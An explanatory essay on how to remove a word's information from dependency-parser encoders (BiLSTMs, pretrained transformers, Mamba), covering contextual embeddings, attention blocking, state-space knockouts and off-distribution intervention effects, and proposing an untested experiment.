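In Falenska and Kuhn's parsers, information about *Paris* entered the encoder through one input vector, so deleting that vector removed almost all of it. Around the time they published the test, parsers began to take their word vectors from large models pretrained on unlabelled text. These models process the whole sentence before the parser's own encoder starts, so each word's input vector already contains some information about the other words.

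### Input vectors that already contain context

Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing*, added such vectors to both of Kiperwasser and Goldberg's parser types. For each word, they joined a vector from ELMo or BERT to the parser's usual word vector and passed the result to the BiLSTM. These are the average LAS results on 13 treebanks:

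| Pretrained vectors | Transition-based | Graph-based |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 81.8 |
| ELMo | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| BERT | 84.9 | 84.9 |

The transition-based parser gained more in every language. Kulmizev and colleagues think this is because the new vectors provide information about the whole sentence at each word, which helps a greedy parser avoid mistakes. If so, the vectors contain the structural context that Falenska and Kuhn's test is supposed to remove.

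Falenska and colleagues give the input vector of their 2020 parser as

x_i = e(w_i) ∘ e(t_i) ∘ BiLSTM_char(w_i) ∘ ELMo(w_1..w_n, i)

The first three parts represent token i's word form, its part-of-speech tag and its letters. The fourth is ELMo's output for token i, which depends on the whole sentence, so deleting x_4 from *The letter from Paris arrived late* leaves traces of *Paris* in the other five vectors. A parser trained with such deletions could learn to recover the missing word from these traces, and LAS might then hardly fall, no matter how useful *Paris* was. Rerunning ELMo on the shortened sentence prevents this, because the fourth part becomes ELMo(w_1..w_n without w_4, i).

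Even the 2019 parsers had a small leak of this kind, because an automatic tagger chose the tags from the complete sentence. The tag of *from* may therefore have depended slightly on *Paris*. A strict test would also rerun the tagger after removing a token.

The 2020 experiments also suggest that transition-based and graph-based parsers have become more alike. When Falenska and colleagues combined the predictions of six parsers, three of each type reached 86.63 LAS, the same as six graph-based parsers. Mixing the types did improve accuracy when the parsers used neither a BiLSTM nor ELMo.

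Many parsers soon had no BiLSTM from which to delete a vector. In *Applying Occam's Razor to Transformer-Based Dependency Parsing*, Grünewald, Friedrich and Kuhn (2020) took word vectors from XLM-R, a large multilingual transformer, and fine-tuned it (continued training it) on the treebank. Adding three BiLSTM layers on top lowered average LAS from 91.72 to 91.52. LAS fell on 11 of 12 treebanks and rose only on German, by 0.13 points. Grünewald and colleagues caution that an LSTM might still help parsers that also train their own word or character vectors.

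Transformers complicate the test in practice because they split many words into pieces. XLM-R splits a Finnish word into 1.9 pieces on average, and the parser uses only the first piece's vector. An experimenter has to remove every piece of a word, or much of the word will remain.

### Which encoders parsers use now

Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP*, describe pretrained transformers as the dominant choice for labelling words, and their parsing results show why. They trained several encoders to predict a tree as one label per word, much as Strzyz and colleagues had done. The table gives average LAS over ten treebanks, using the best label scheme for each:

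| Encoder | Pretrained | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, left to right | Yes | 45.08 |
| LSTM or xLSTM, left to right | No | 57.88 |
| LSTM or xLSTM, both directions | No | 76.93 |
| XLM-R | Yes | 87.49 |

The xLSTM is a recent redesign of the LSTM, and Mamba-2 is a different kind of recurrent model. A biaffine parser, now the standard graph-based design, averaged 89.85, higher than any of these labelling systems. It scores each possible arc by multiplying the vectors of the head and dependent with learned weights.

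*AfriSUD* (2026), on African languages, and *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) both fine-tune pretrained transformers with a biaffine scorer on top. *Transfer Learning for an Endangered Slavic Variety* (2026) still uses a BiLSTM parser, for Pomak. *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (Guan, Buzaaba and Fellbaum, 2026) compares parsers on twelve languages, and its results support that choice for small treebanks. On Xhosa, with 369 training sentences, a BiLSTM parser reached 70.38 LAS, against 66.00 for AfroXLMR-large, a transformer adapted to African languages. On French, with 10,000 sentences, the transformer reached 95.81 and the BiLSTM 93.51. Guan and colleagues estimate that the transformer overtakes the BiLSTM at about 850 sentences, and that another transformer, RemBERT, needs about 1,340. These estimates come from a curve fitted to only twelve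 languages, and the BiLSTM parser received correct part-of-speech tags, which may have helped it.

Guan and colleagues gave their BiLSTM parser static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. The original deletion test would work unchanged on such a parser. For most other current parsers, the experimenter has to remove the word from a transformer.

### Blocking a word in a transformer

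The simplest method is still to delete the word from the text. But BERT adds a position vector to each token's input vector, so deleting *Paris* changes the position of *arrived* from 5 to 4. With a transformer, the experimenter can instead leave the word in place and block attention to it.

In each layer, attention adds to a token's vector h_i a weighted average of information from all tokens. Leaving out some details,

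new h_i = h_i + Σ_j a_ij × V h_j, where a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

V contains learned weights, and s_ij is a score for how much token i should draw on token j. Setting s_i4 to minus infinity makes a_i4 zero, so token i receives nothing directly from *Paris*. The other attention weights for token i grow so that they still add up to 1.

Blocking attention to a word leaves the other words' position numbers unchanged, so it avoids the changes in distance that complicate deletion. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention for this reason when it tests which tokens affect a language model's output. In a parser, blocking would also let *arrived* keep its own state while the other words lose access to it. By contrast, when Falenska and Kuhn removed s0 from the BiLSTM, s0 no longer had a recomputed state for the scorer to use.

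The block has to apply in every layer and to every other word. Take *People there waited* and a toy transformer with two layers, in which each layer simply replaces a word's vector with the average of all the vectors it can attend to. We want to remove *there* from the final vector of *waited*:

| Where attention to *there* is blocked | Share of *there* in the final vector of *waited* |
|---|---|
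| Nowhere | 1/3 |
| Both layers, for *People* and *waited* | 0 |
| Second layer only, for *People* and *waited* | 1/3 |
| First layer only, for *People* and *waited* | 1/9 |
| Both layers, for *waited* only | 1/6 |

Blocking only the second layer doesn't reduce the share of *there* in this example. After the first layer, the vectors of *People* and *waited* are each one third *there*, and averaging them preserves that third. If we block only *waited* from attending to *there*, it still receives the information through *People*, which picks it up in the first layer and passes it on in the second. A real transformer learns its weights, so the shares would be different, but the routes are the same.

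*CASE* (2026) formalizes the last row for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. If the answer can't attend to the instruction, it can depend on the instruction only through the reasoning in between. The proof relies on attention being the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, which is also why a complete block works.

In trained models, information about a token can spread to the surrounding words within a few layers. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) blocked the surrounding words from attending to a name that the model was supposed to copy, then restored their attention in a few layers at a time. One or two layers were enough for these words to pick up information critical for copying the name. The mixing also increases with depth. According to *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), 18% of the vectors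 in BERT's sixth layer get a larger contribution from some other token than from their own, and 30% do in the last two layers.

An intervention in a late layer can therefore seem harmless even if the word was essential. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) replaced the vectors of all earlier tokens in language models with random ones at a single layer. When the task was to name capital cities, this did little harm from about layer 20 to 25 onwards, presumably because the models had already gathered the information they needed.

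Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, propose a way to measure this loss of control. They study image classifiers that rely on a visual cue, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. At one layer at a time, they replace the internal states at the cue's location with those from a copy of the image without the cue. Their measure for layer l is

W_l = (score with the cue − score after replacement at l) / (score with the cue − score without the cue)

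W_l is 1 when the replacement reverses the cue's whole effect and 0 when it changes nothing. In their experiments, information about the cue first spread to other parts of the image while W_l remained high. Deeper in the network, W_l fell and stayed low. An experimenter could find out how early an intervention has to start in a parser by computing the same curve for *Paris*, using a sentence with a placeholder as the copy.

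### Mamba and other state-space models

Mamba belongs to a family of recurrent models called state-space models. Like an LSTM, it goes through a text in order and updates a running state h:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t u_t
y_t = C_t h_t

u_t is the input at token t and y_t the output. A_t determines how much of the old state survives, B_t how much of the new token enters and C_t what the layer passes on. In Mamba, all three can depend on the current token. The contribution of token k to the output at a later token q is

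C_q × A_q × … × A_(k+1) × B_k u_k

An experimenter can set this term to zero without deleting the token from the sequence, but the result is different from deletion. Suppose the state is a single number, every A_t is 0.8 and each word adds 1. After *People there waited*, the state consists of these parts:

| Treatment of *there* | From *People* | From *there* | From *waited* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left intact | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |
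| Contribution set to zero | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting *there* removes one update to the recurrent state, so the state retains more information about *People*. *Dynamic Vision Mamba* (2025) describes a practical consequence for image models that skip unimportant parts of a picture to save time. A model trained with those parts set to zero performs worse when they are removed at run time.

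Setting the contribution to zero preserves the number of updates, but *there* can still affect the state in other ways. A_2, which determines how much of *People* remains in the state, may still depend on *there*. Mamba also applies a short convolution before the state update that mixes each token into the next three, so the input for *waited* already contains some of *there*.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) concluded that these operations make it difficult to cut the link between just two tokens. They instead replaced a token's vector before the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens, which kept all later tokens from receiving the original through this path. They did this ten layers at a time, for 700 facts such as the sport that Michael Jordan played. Blocking the words outside the subject's name in the early-to-middle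 layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject had the largest effect in the early layers and again around layers 43 to 48. When they blocked only the subject's last token in the earliest layers, later layers partly compensated, much like the self-repair seen in transformers.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut single links between tokens by setting the term for that pair to zero. They tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba on 672 facts that all the models could complete, blocking nine layers at a time. In every model, the correct answer became much less likely when they cut the final token's link to the subject in the later-middle layers. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of the features, where A_t is closest to 1, had about the same effect as blocking all of them, while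 blocking the fastest-decaying third had little effect. This makes sense because information from a distant word can only survive many updates if each one preserves most of the state.

Of the two Mamba studies, Sen Sharma and colleagues' method is closer to Falenska and Kuhn's parser test. Their intervention also changes the states of the tokens in between, which they consider a drawback, but Falenska and Kuhn's test is meant to remove a word from all the other states. However, both Mamba studies leave the word intact in the remaining layers, so neither removes it completely. Their results show at which depths a route matters, whereas the drop in a parser's performance is supposed to measure how much the word matters overall.

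The models' internal weights cannot replace such tests. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) rewrites the state updates of Falcon-Mamba-7B as attention weights and finds that the first token receives more weight than any other, and that this effect grows in deeper layers. But when Endy and colleagues blocked the first token, they found no strong dependence on it, unlike in GPT-2. Both findings can be true if the first token receives a lot of weight but contributes little that is needed for the prediction.

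A more basic obstacle to testing a Mamba parser is that the Mamba-2 model Ezquerro and colleagues used processes the sentence only from left to right. The state of *letter* can't contain anything about the later words *Paris* and *arrived*, so removing either one would leave it unchanged, regardless of what would happen in a bidirectional parser. Processing in one direction probably explains much of the model's low score of 45.08, although even the one-directional LSTMs did better. An experiment on this model would mostly explain the behaviour of a bad parser. Bidirectional xLSTMs are more promising to test, and deletion should work on them as it does on a BiLSTM.

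### Internal states that never normally occur

Deleting a word from the text may produce an odd sentence, but the model still processes it in the usual way. Blocking attention or zeroing part of a state update changes the processing itself and may produce internal states that no sentence would.

Endy and colleagues cut the final token's link to itself in the last layers of Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba. The probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1 instead of falling, however unlikely that answer had been before. They have no explanation for this. The link probably doesn't suppress an answer that the models would otherwise give with near certainty. The intervention may have pushed the models into a state where their probabilities no longer mean much.

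*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions produce states outside a model's natural range. Such states can activate otherwise dormant parts of the network, so an experiment may appear to confirm a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Not every unnatural state is misleading, so *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases where it is known whether an intervention misleads, and uses them to evaluate methods for detecting misleading interventions. It also cites evidence that replacing a state distorts the estimate more when the new state is further from the original.

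An experimenter with a transformer parser could test whether side effects of removing a word explain the drop in LAS by removing it in two ways, deleting it from the text and blocking it in every layer. Deletion changes the distances between the remaining words but doesn't interfere with attention, while blocking interferes with attention but keeps the distances the same. If both lowered LAS by about the same amount, neither side effect would be likely to explain most of the drop. If blocking lowered it far more, unnatural states in the model would be an obvious possible cause.

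### The experiment that is still missing

No one appears to have published a repeat of Falenska and Kuhn's test on a parser with a pretrained transformer or a state-space model. The Mamba studies concern factual statements, and the parser comparisons by Kulmizev, Grünewald, Guan, Ezquerro and their colleagues measure accuracy without removing words from the encoder.

Repeating the test on a pretrained transformer would be feasible. A sentence of n words needs at most n + 1 encodings, as with the BiLSTM, although each one takes much more computation. Grünewald and colleagues' parser would be a convenient starting point because they masked tokens with a probability of 15% during training. The parser should therefore cope fairly well with a mask symbol in place of a word, and the experimenter could test every position without training a new model.

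Retraining would also be different, because Falenska and Kuhn's parsers learned everything from sentences processed with the deletions in place, while fine-tuning XLM-R with words missing would start from weights learned on complete text. XLM-R has had far more data than a small BiLSTM from which to learn which words tend to occur together, so it may be better at predicting the missing words and so show smaller drops. But a few thousand treebank sentences may be too few to adapt such a large model to gaps in its input, which would make the drops larger.
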